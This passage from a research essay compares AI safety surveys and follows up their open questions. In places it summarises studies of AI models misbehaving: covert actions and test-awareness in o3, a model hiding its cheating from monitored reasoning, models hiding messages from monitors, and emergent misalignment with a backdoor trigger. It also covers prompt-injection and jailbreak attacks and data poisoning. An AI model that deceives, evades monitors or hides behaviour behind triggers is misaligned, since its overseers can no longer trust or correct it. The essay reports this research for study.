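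"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" treats the other two threads of interpretability mostly as secondary. It presents methods for explaining individual decisions as tools for describing components and, under each of the two approaches, briefly discusses models that are interpretable by design. It covers research on how mechanisms form during training mainly under applications, as a way to predict new capabilities, whereas Barez and colleagues later made this research one of their six orientations.

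Sharkey and colleagues leave doubts about the whole field until just before the conclusion. There they write that interpretability has so far produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in the real world. They report criticism that researchers leave out comparisons with simpler methods and judge their own tools too leniently. They also cite Krishnan's 2020 argument that, if the real aim is fairness or safety, asking for interpretability treats one possible solution as though it were the problem. Barez and colleagues raise a similar question at the start of their survey, where far more readers will see it.

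In the same late section, Sharkey and colleagues warn about how outsiders use the field's results. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false and say it was used to lobby against regulation.

### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

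Three months before *Open Problems* appeared, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argued in *Mechanistic?* that the field's name had at least four meanings. The narrow technical meaning covers only work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical meaning covers any work that looks at a network's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers any work from a particular community, many of whose members entered the field out of concern about AI risk. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

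Their example of the narrow technical meaning is the discovery of *induction heads*. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its attention components find an earlier "A" and attend to what followed it. Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace the entire causal path from input to output. Induction heads would fail that test because they are only one stage of the path.

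The narrow cultural meaning describes who wrote a paper rather than what they did. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular 2022 guide in which Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper that used it to edit what a model knew, but did not class that paper as mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the term's history. Chris Olah coined it around 2020 to distinguish his group's work on image models from *saliency* methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. In computer vision this was a new direction. The community then moved to language models, where natural language processing researchers had been publishing on network internals since at least 2016 and running their own workshop since 2018. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so many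 newcomers never learned about the earlier work.

They also say that researchers from the older tradition began to call their own work mechanistic because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and charities had given millions of dollars for it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older tradition, and much of their evidence consists of guides and social media posts. They did not survey researchers about their use of the word. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, among others, and credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. Their history is a reasoned account by participants, specific enough for others to check.

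Sharkey and colleagues cite the paper and accept that people use the term inconsistently. They give their own technical definition, which is work on the mechanisms that allow networks to generalise. In a parenthesis, they add that the name also has more cultural origins, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

The review's definition of "mechanistic" does not quite match either of the technical meanings. It is wider than the narrow one because it includes probes, which can detect a correlation without showing that the network uses the information. The review also leaves the historical complaint mostly unanswered. Its account of the mechanistic thread begins with work on image models and lists probes among the more recent research. It mentions that probes came from natural language processing and date back to 2015 only much later, in the part on concept-based methods. The bibliography includes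 the older work, but the history in the introduction is largely the one that Saphra and Wiegreffe objected to.

### What reviews do to the work they cover

Whether a review's framing matters depends on what readers do with it. The most detailed evidence is still McMahan and McFarland's study of Annual Reviews articles. Their median loss of nearly 40% of citations applies only to papers that reviews covered. For an average paper in the model, the estimated loss after a first review was about 11%. They explain that papers no review covered contain no information about the effect and may pull the estimated average towards zero. A minority of covered papers gained citations, and citations more than doubled for only about 12% of that minority.

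Their analysis of how fields change is more relevant to framing. They treated two papers as connected whenever a later paper cited both. For each review, they mapped the connections among its cited works during the seven years before it was published and the seven years after. Before a review, these works typically formed several tight clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards, the clusters loosened, and more of the connections ran through a few central papers.

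New fields may well consolidate like this without a review. To allow for that, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere. Clusters still loosened more after the Annual Reviews articles than after the matched ones, but the difference was only 0.07 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.21 before matching. Distances between papers in the network also shortened more, by about 0.11 of a standard deviation.

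These effects are small, but they held up when McMahan and McFarland ignored every later paper that cited the article, which suggests that a review can influence people who don't cite it. Annual Reviews articles were also especially likely to cite their authors' own work, but there was no sign that being in such a review gave self-cited papers an extra boost towards the centre of the field.

The study's comparison group limits how far its results apply to AI safety. The matched articles included ordinary reviews from other journals, so the results show what an invited review in a prestigious series adds beyond an ordinary review. *Open Problems* has well-known authors and a major funder, but it was a preprint that later appeared in TMLR, so it may have more in common with the comparison group. In *Review papers and the creative destruction of the research literature*, a post on the Impact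 of Social Sciences blog, McMahan (2021) went beyond the data when he wrote that reviews shape subfields "through the eyes of their authors" and could reinforce existing barriers of gender or race. The study measured citations and did not test whether later researchers came to share the reviewers' opinions.

*The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), however, found no significant change in citations to biomedical papers published in 1990 after a review first cited them in 1992 or 1995. The study covered one field and used a simpler method, but its result is a reason not to assume that a 40% loss is the general rule.

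*Literature reviews and innovation*, from the innovation newsletter New Things Under the Sun, assesses the evidence on cause and effect. Matching on numbers can't rule out differences that only specialists in a field would notice, so the ideal study would publish some finished reviews at random and withhold the rest. The closest study to this is a 2019 experiment in which Thompson and Hanley commissioned 98 Wikipedia articles on chemistry and econometrics from graduate students and published a random half. Papers cited in the published articles later received 91% more citations than papers cited in the withheld ones.

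The experiment is good evidence that summaries can change what researchers cite. It increased citations to the original papers, whereas McMahan and McFarland found that reviews reduced them for most papers. The difference may arise because few academics will cite Wikipedia itself, so they cite the paper they found there. A journal review, however, is easy to cite in place of the original work.

No comparable study of AI safety seems to exist. Such a study would have to track links between preprints, forum posts and company websites, whereas McMahan and McFarland's data did not even include conference proceedings. It would also have to separate the influence of reviews from that of prominent laboratories, which can shape research without a review. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Anthropic's work often sets the field's direction, and that its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders inspired a flurry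 of follow-up papers.

### Whether the frame spread and lasted

A review can reflect its authors' framing even if no one else adopts it, or if readers adopt it and drop it a year later. The statement of contributions, the space given to reverse engineering and the history in the introduction are good evidence that *Open Problems* reflects its authors' framing, although that framing belongs more to the people who assembled the paper than to all 29 authors.

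The evidence that readers adopted the framing of *Open Problems* is mixed. The 2025 Shallow Review refers readers to the paper for a "strong" frame but says that the frame is no use for descriptive purposes. This criticism is fair for a review that tries to list everything researchers do, because *Open Problems* distinguishes methods by how they ought to work, while research groups tend to organise themselves around a technique or a practical problem, such as sparse coding or detecting when a model lies. Yet the Shallow Review borrows some of the paper's vocabulary. It has headings for both reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability, and it describes reverse engineering as decomposing a model, describing its components and validating the result. It also adds about ten other headings.

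Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also accept part of the frame. They cite *Open Problems* for the field's methods and assumptions and agree that the field needs to explain how networks generalise. However, their own definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. In the preprint, they say that this separates mechanistic interpretability from concept-based interpretability, which Sharkey and colleagues had counted as one of the field's two approaches. Ayonrinde had also written an earlier paper with Sharkey, so even this partial agreement does not show that the frame has spread beyond Sharkey's collaborators.

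The definition that Sharkey and colleagues proposed in January 2025 had not settled the line between mechanistic and other methods by the end of the year. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey from November 2025, still describes that line as blurred, and gives probing as an example of an older technique that people now often class as mechanistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites both *Open Problems* and Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, but a citation alone does not show that it adopted either paper's categories.

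Because a funder commissioned the review, its categories could have had their greatest practical effect on grants. For instance, a call for proposals that asked applicants to work on decomposition or validation would lead to several years of research on those topics. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether this happened.

It is too early to say much about whether the framing of *Open Problems* will last, and the first signs are not strong. Barez and colleagues organised their 2026 survey around different categories, and their insistence on causal tests is closer to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical meaning. The idea of reverse engineering has lasted, but it predates *Open Problems*. Anthropic researchers had defined the field by it in 2021, and the organisers of a large workshop did so again in 2024.

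Those organisers included Barez and four people who co-wrote *Open Problems*: Mor Geva, Atticus Geiger, Nanda and Max Tegmark. Stella Biderman worked on both reviews. Where the 2025 and 2026 reviews agree, it may be because the same people have been talking to each other.

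## "Foundational Challenges" (2024) and whether lists of questions outlast summaries of results

*Open Problems* covers one subfield, but nine months earlier a larger group had drawn up a similar list for the safety of large language models as a whole. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions in about 100 pages of main text. The group posted it in April 2024, and TMLR published it that September.

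Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding, such as how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, or how its abilities change as it grows. Six concern the methods companies use to develop and deploy models. Those methods include *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. The last five are sociotechnical and cover whose values models should follow, misuse, trust, economic effects and governance.

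Each challenge begins with a survey of what researchers have found and ends with a numbered list of questions. Because the survey and the questions date from the same time, the paper is a good place to test whether questions outlast results.

Usman Anwar of the University of Cambridge is the first of 42 authors. The title page credits 14 others with a "major contribution" and 16 with an "advisory role", and 11 carry neither label. The advisers include Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger, who was then also at Cambridge. As with *Open Problems*, a well-known name on the title page is weak evidence for any particular question. Unlike in that paper, no author here lists a commercial AI developer as an affiliation, and the text reflects this outside perspective in places. For example, Anwar and colleagues complain that companies offer the most capable models only as an online service, which limits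 independent audits.

TMLR asks its referees whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. That is a reasonable test of a summary of results, but a question contains no claim for a referee to check. Passing peer review is therefore weak evidence that "Foundational Challenges" lists the right 200 questions.

### Nine questions followed up

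A new experiment can supersede a result within weeks, while a question stays useful until someone answers it. The table below lists every twentieth question, from 20 to 180, to check how far this holds. Selecting by number prevents cherry-picking and gives three questions from each group.

A question is "answered" if later work has settled it, and "partly answered" if later work has settled a substantial part of it. It is "open" if researchers have not solved the problem, even if they understand it better. It is "moot" if newer systems have removed the reason for asking it.

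| No. | Question, shortened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | How do a model's capabilities depend on one another, and can a taxonomy capture this? | Partly answered |
| 40 | What are scaling laws for single tasks for, and how far must they extrapolate? | Open |
| 60 | How can people prevent and detect collusion between AI agents? | Open |
| 80 | Can better fine-tuning methods generalise more reliably? | Partly answered |
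| 100 | Are there general strategies for learning the concepts that superhuman models use? | Open |
| 120 | Can designers build secure systems around models that are not robust? | Partly answered |
| 140 | How far will technical convenience decide which values models learn? | Open |
| 160 | How well do models represent the Global South, and what harmful representations do they contain? | Partly answered |
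| 180 | How can models support all the world's languages equally? | Open |

Researchers have made the most progress on question 120, which concerns attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Anwar and colleagues described a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. One plans the task and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads the text but cannot act on it. They did not know how well this would work or how much it would reduce performance. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues built a system on the same idea that completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with a provable guarantee of security. An undefended system completed 84%, so the loss in performance was fairly small.

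Defences that don't change the basic design have done worse. Also in 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Another part of Question 120 was whether researchers could design effective attacks on hardened systems, and they clearly can.

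For question 80, Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that teaches a model a written set of rules and trains it to reason about them before acting. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have disclosed, in 13% of test cases before this training and 0.4% after. Some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and took fewer covert actions when they did.

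The other two partial answers are narrower. Zhou and colleagues, who include one of the major contributors to the 2024 paper, published 18 scales in 2025 for rating what a test question demands of a model. They used the scales to build ability profiles of 15 models and to predict how the models would do on new tasks. The scales are a usable taxonomy, but they do not show which abilities depend on which. For question 160, Mitchell and colleagues released a set of stereotypes in 16 languages, so researchers can now test models for them outside English, though stereotypes are only one part of how a model represents a region.

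Open question 40 may have become harder. Anwar and colleagues reported that researchers had tested the leading methods for predicting performance on single tasks only up to twice the scale of the data used to fit them. They mentioned a much stricter standard from elsewhere in science, that a law should hold over at least a hundredfold range. In 2025 Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data and found predictable scaling on individual tasks in only 39% of cases.

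For question 60, Zolkowski and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could not hide short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could if they had a private place to work and had agreed on a code. The finding is reassuring only about the models they tested. For question 180, Xuan and colleagues gave models the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages.

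Question 100 came out of successful research on the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers had extracted chess concepts unknown to people and taught some of them to expert players, but the method appeared highly specific to AlphaZero. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious candidate for a general method, but their unstable features are a drawback.

No single experiment could answer question 140. The question builds on the observation that developers focused on making models helpful and harmless because honesty takes more work to evaluate. The concern has grown since 2024 because developers now do much of their training on tasks where a program can check the answer.

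### Why the questions lasted

All nine questions are still relevant, and none has been fully answered. Many of the findings printed near them have not lasted as well. Anwar and colleagues wrote that people used language models chiefly for search and chat, which was true then but is far from true of today's agents. They reported that recent studies had found models no more helpful than an internet search for making biological weapons, but in May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help. They also reported that using ChatGPT could cost up to 15 times as much in some languages as in others, because its software splits text in those languages into more pieces. A month after the preprint, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which needed less than a quarter as many pieces for Gujarati as before.

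This section discusses these findings because they became outdated, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the paper's findings did. They do illustrate how questions differ from results, since in each case the related question remained relevant after the evidence that prompted it became outdated.

However, the questions have lasted partly because they are so broad. Someone could give a partial yes to "Can we develop more sophisticated finetuning methods with better generalization properties?" every year for decades. Narrower questions get answered sooner. Question 121, for example, is whether a model can correct course after it has begun to comply with a harmful request. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to open with something like "Sure, I can help", because it then tends to keep complying. Anwar and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples where the model starts to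 comply and then refuses. Qi and colleagues tried very similar training and reported in 2025 that it made models considerably more resistant to several common attacks. So the answer to question 121 is yes, though not against every attack.

A question can also go out of date because of an assumption inside it. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants text in a model's training data to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Anwar and colleagues encouraged researchers to find out what percentage of the pretraining data an attacker would have to poison. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, so the required percentage shrank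 as the data grew. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and more dangerous behaviour might require more documents. Still, a student who had designed a thesis around the percentage would have been measuring the wrong thing, and could not have known it from the question.

### Models trained to reason at length

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the same month TMLR published the paper. Such models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They learn this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail. During training, one of its models improved from solving 15.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition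 on a single attempt to solving 71.0%.

"Foundational Challenges" appeared before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became a major stage of training. It discusses step-by-step reasoning mainly as something that a user brings out with the right prompt, although it also cites early work on training models with worked solutions. Its account of poisoning lists three stages of training, in the last of which the model learns from human ratings of its answers.

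The omission directly affects about 14 questions, or less than 7% of the list. Seven are about reasoning ability, and five are about reasoning that a model writes out in words or code. The other two are about how reinforcement learning scales and which of the three training stages is most vulnerable to poisoning.

These questions have aged differently. The one about training stages now needs to include a fourth stage. Question 45 was whether training on written reasoning robustly improves a model's reasoning, and the success of reasoning models has largely settled that it can. Question 46, on the theoretical limits of models that take intermediate steps, has become more relevant. Anwar and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot work out in a single pass whether a path connects two points in a network. With enough intermediate steps, it can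 in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They caution that a transformer may be able to express a solution without being able to learn it. Still, the paper gave readers some idea of why longer reasoning might help before any company offered it.

Question 111 in "Foundational Challenges" is whether supervising a model's written reasoning makes that reasoning a more or less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. The question was on the list a year before this experiment, while the text around it discusses much weaker systems.

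### A gap as a newcomer would meet it

Other omissions are harder to spot because they aren't tied to a famous product. Betley and colleagues reported one of the most surprising omitted findings in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. *Open Problems*, which is also a list of questions, had appeared as a preprint a month earlier.

"Emergent Misalignment" (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The fine-tuned model then answered open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On the eight questions in the main test, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The eight questions were selected to bring out the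 effect, and the rate was lower on a wider set.

A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. So the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when they contained the trigger, so someone testing the model without the phrase would not have noticed the misalignment.

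A newcomer who has read only the 2024 paper and wants to know what harm fine-tuning can do won't get help from searching for "emergent", because the paper uses the word for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow and for the behaviour of groups of agents. The most relevant section describes how fine-tuning generalises unpredictably, and question 79 is about developing benchmarks to study this. But the section's main examples are of good training that doesn't generalise far enough, such as safety training conducted mostly in English, which can fail when a request is in a less common language or in encoded text. Betley and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which bad training generalises much too broadly.

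Two other passages come close to the idea that a model could infer a bad character from bad examples. One reports that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so that the model complies with harmful requests. The other describes a model trained on text stating that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When asked to play Pangolin, the model answered in German. A very alert reader might have combined the two passages and wondered about this, but Anwar and colleagues do not make that connection.

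A newcomer doesn't yet know which term to search for. They can start instead from the papers cited in the passages closest to their topic, and use a citation index to list later work that cites those papers, newest first. For example, the paper on fine-tuning that undoes safety training leads to a paper by Betley and colleagues, which cites it. A newcomer who starts from the Pangolin experiment can find the same paper by looking up Owain Evans, who worked on both studies. They can also look for newer research agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review.

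Once the newcomer knows the phrase "emergent misalignment", related work is easy to find by searching. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (June 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features resembling a "misaligned persona" that became more active in emergently misaligned models. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) take the effect as established and ask why it varies so much from one question to another.

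Zhang and colleagues first varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find a different solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example. They then found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Finally, they compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on the training prompts and on the evaluation questions, and found moderate or high overlap between the two sets of shifts.

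If earlier activations predict later misbehaviour, what the model learned before the narrow fine-tuning must be part of the explanation. This bears on question 77 in "Foundational Challenges", about how far pretraining determines the concepts a model uses and how far fine-tuning can change them. Although the 2024 paper did not describe the phenomenon, researchers are now using it to study this question.

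### Two hundred questions and no ranking

An obvious complaint about such a list is that it sets no priorities. Anwar and colleagues say that each question is roughly the size of a dissertation, so no researcher could answer all two hundred, and each has to choose which to work on.

"Foundational Challenges" is selective about the problems it includes. It calls a challenge foundational if assuring safety would be very difficult without overcoming it. Among these, it prioritizes challenges that are not speculative, are ready for research and are highly relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming models. It advises newcomers to "pick and choose sections that best align with their interests" and describes its agenda as comprehensive but not exhaustive.

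These criteria determine which problems made the list, but not which to work on first. Excluding speculative problems keeps out a good deal of guesswork, but it also favours dangers that someone has already documented, and in early 2024 nobody had documented emergent misalignment.

"Foundational Challenges" doesn't rank its questions, so readers may take the length of each list as a sign of importance. There are 18 questions on how scale affects capabilities and 17 on interpretability, but only six on the risks of AI agents and six on poisoning. These lengths may have seemed a reasonable guide when people used models mainly for chat, but they are a poor one now, even though the six questions about agents are still good.

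A ranking of the questions in "Foundational Challenges" might well have become outdated sooner than the questions themselves, and the paper's 42 authors might never have agreed on one. But without a ranking, newcomers have to decide which questions to prioritize, and they are both the paper's main intended readers and the least equipped to decide. The list is most useful to a student whose supervisor can point out which questions have seen progress since 2024.

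## "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025) and how a search rule decides what counts as the field

Anwar and colleagues chose their 18 challenges by judgement, as the interpretability reviewers had chosen their methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) chose the papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* mostly by a written search rule, which makes it a systematic review. They posted it in February 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published it by May. Balint Gyevnar was at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. Schmidt Sciences, which paid for *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also supported Kasirzadeh's work on this review.

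"AI Safety for Everyone" examines whether AI safety research is as preoccupied with *existential risk* as public debate suggests. The term covers human extinction and other catastrophes from which humanity could never recover.

### How 2,783 papers became 383

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index mostly peer-reviewed work from many disciplines. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also had to contain a word for some stage in the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning. That last condition can't have excluded many papers, because the accepted words included "system", "data" and "model".

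The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by *snowball sampling*, which means following citations from a few starting papers. They started from 11 they considered highly influential, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI safety via debate*.

They then screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or were too closely tied to one application to offer general lessons. This left 383 papers, about one in seven of those screened.

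"AI Safety for Everyone" sorts the papers it reviews by method and type of risk, building on a scheme that DeepMind's safety team published in 2018. The sorting is based on keywords supplied by each paper's authors and others that the reviewers added, merging and refining them as they read. The reviewers accept that this introduces some annotator bias, but think its effect is minimal because there were so many papers. However, a large sample doesn't remove a bias that always runs in the same direction, and they report no measure of agreement between annotators.

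The search may also be harder to repeat than it looks. The printed queries seem broad enough to return far more than 2,666 papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't explain in the preprint what else narrowed the results. They said they would release the annotated papers and their code after peer review, which would help others repeat the search.

### Eight types of risk, and an argument

The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that make a model less accurate. After that, in descending order, come:

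- lack of monitoring, which includes most work on interpretability
- misspecification, where designers misunderstand what a system is for or what it needs
- lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that don't match human preferences
- unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
- adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model
- changing conditions, where the world no longer resembles the training data
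- undesirable behaviour, such as tampering with one's own reward or resisting correction.

The few papers directly about existential risk are in the last and smallest group. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its public image, and they see three dangers in presenting it mainly as protection against existential risk. Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded. The public may think that safety concerns only extreme scenarios. People who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures altogether. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would rather treat AI safety as the latest branch of technological safety, alongside the safety of aircraft and medicines, while research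 on existential risk continues.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

The paper's finding that the field is broad depends heavily on the search words. In statistics, a "robust" method is one that outliers have little effect on, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers about outliers. "Safe" also has a technical meaning. Several of the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite are about *safe semi-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and "safe" means that the unlabelled examples shouldn't make the model worse. This work is useful, but many people in either camp would hesitate to call it AI safety.

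In an earlier study, summarised in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, Juric and colleagues used different search terms and found different topics. They searched the same two databases and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. Interpretability had grown the most, and their emerging topics included reward hacking and interruptibility, terms from the alignment literature. The results don't contradict each other, because Juric and colleagues measured growth while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ranked topics by size, but they would give a newcomer quite different impressions of the field.

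The search terms for "AI Safety for Everyone" also left out "bias", "fair" and "privacy", a surprising omission given the title. A paper on discrimination could be included only if it also mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, or if a citation led to it. Privacy still appears under two of the review's eight headings, but discrimination has no heading of its own.

Sorting papers by technical problem doesn't show why people wrote them. A researcher worried about extinction and one worried about faulty medical software might both work on interpretability, and both papers would count as work on monitoring. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe that the same technical ideas serve short-term and long-term concerns, and take this as a reason to bring the two together. It is a good reason, but because of this overlap, the small number of papers explicitly about existential risk is weak evidence of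 how many researchers have it in mind.

The review doesn't test the claim that the existential framing puts researchers off, though it may well be true. Testing it would require a survey of people who considered entering the field, including those who stayed out. If anything, the variety of the 383 papers shows that many people worked on safety problems regardless of the framing.

The evidence about the public is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines that described AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than catastrophic risks, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from immediate harms. This eases one worry about the framing, but the experiments measured what people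 feared from AI, not what they thought "AI safety" meant.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections in the Tech Policy Press article. The first is that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that aircraft rules became strict through decades of learning from failures. That reply is convincing for failures that people can survive and investigate, but those most worried about extinction fear a failure that would leave no chance to learn. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh accepts that this focus has value, but thinks it does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

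No direct rebuttal of the review seems to have appeared. The closest thing to one is Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which draws the field's boundary differently, counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose limiting the field to catastrophes. But they also oppose defining it by the methods of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical arguments about what advanced AI might want and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't define the field that narrowly, and their 383 papers include some philosophy. Still, readers could easily take their comparison with aviation to mean that the engineering is the most valuable part.

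### What a peer-review rule leaves out

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge their review's main limitation. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and included preprints only when citations led to them. They still cite a few laboratory publications, including two interpretability reports that Anthropic published on its own website.

Such a rule is defensible. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also excluded preprints when they analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They reasoned that preprints have not been peer reviewed, that many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and that searching all of arXiv for relevant work would distort the sample.

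But the rule excludes a lot of research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of research cited in public comments to regulators, counted 921 different preprints. Only 401, or 43.5%, had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the rest were too recent to have done so, but a reviewer who waits for them will cover them late. Searching databases can also miss relevant work for other reasons. For *The AI risk repository*, a catalogue of published classifications of AI risks, researchers retrieved more than 17,000 records and kept 43 documents. Their search found only 21 of these, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts' suggestions.

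More importantly, the missing work isn't a random sample. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, keeping control of untrustworthy models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers.

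Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that the field does little research on the catastrophes it warns about. That may be partly right, but they counted only papers in the main conference programmes. Much of the research on scheming and dangerous capabilities appears in preprints and company reports, so their figures are better evidence of what reaches conferences than of what researchers study.

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with harm to Black communities, which is not mentioned in any of the 2,182 safety papers' abstracts. They acknowledge that their definitions assign most research on social bias to ethics, so they also checked which words authors used. In only three of 254 papers focused on race did authors describe racial harm as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro call the scope of safety "a definitional choice" and compare their results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who counted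 general robustness and explainability as safety and so found a larger field at many of the same conferences.

Their yearly counts also show how quickly the 2023 search went out of date. About 85% of the safety papers they found appeared in 2024 or 2025, after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search had ended. Over the six years, the papers shifted in emphasis from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. The 2023 sample, which included many papers on classifiers and simulated agents, could hardly have shown this shift.

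### Starting from the forums instead

*Researching Alignment Research* took the opposite approach and started from forums and blogs. Its corpus, which Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022, contained 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. The theoretical work was mostly on the forum and the applied work mostly on arXiv, so leaving out either source would have made the field look different as well as smaller. Kirchner and colleagues decided for themselves what counted as alignment research. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, later took over the program that collects the texts.

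| | Starting from databases | Starting from forums |
|---|---|---|
| What decides inclusion | Search words and three exclusion rules | The researchers' view of what alignment is |
| Peer-reviewed engineering | Most of the sample | Little, unless it concerns alignment |
| Preprints | A few, through citations | 707 arXiv papers |
| Forum posts | None | 2,138 from the Alignment Forum alone |
| Blogs and laboratory websites | A few, through citations | Some |
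| Newest work | November 2023 | June 2022 |

Both approaches involve judgement. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it to choose the search words and the 11 starting papers, and again to reject six out of seven candidates. Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from well-known surveys in each community, so the papers they found depended partly on how earlier reviewers saw the field.

Some reviewers include preprints but treat them differently. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey from another area of computing, marks each one with a symbol to show that it has not passed peer review. Its authors also rejected preprints below the standard they would expect of a published paper. They kept three of the 78 they found on arXiv.

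### Which one suits a newcomer

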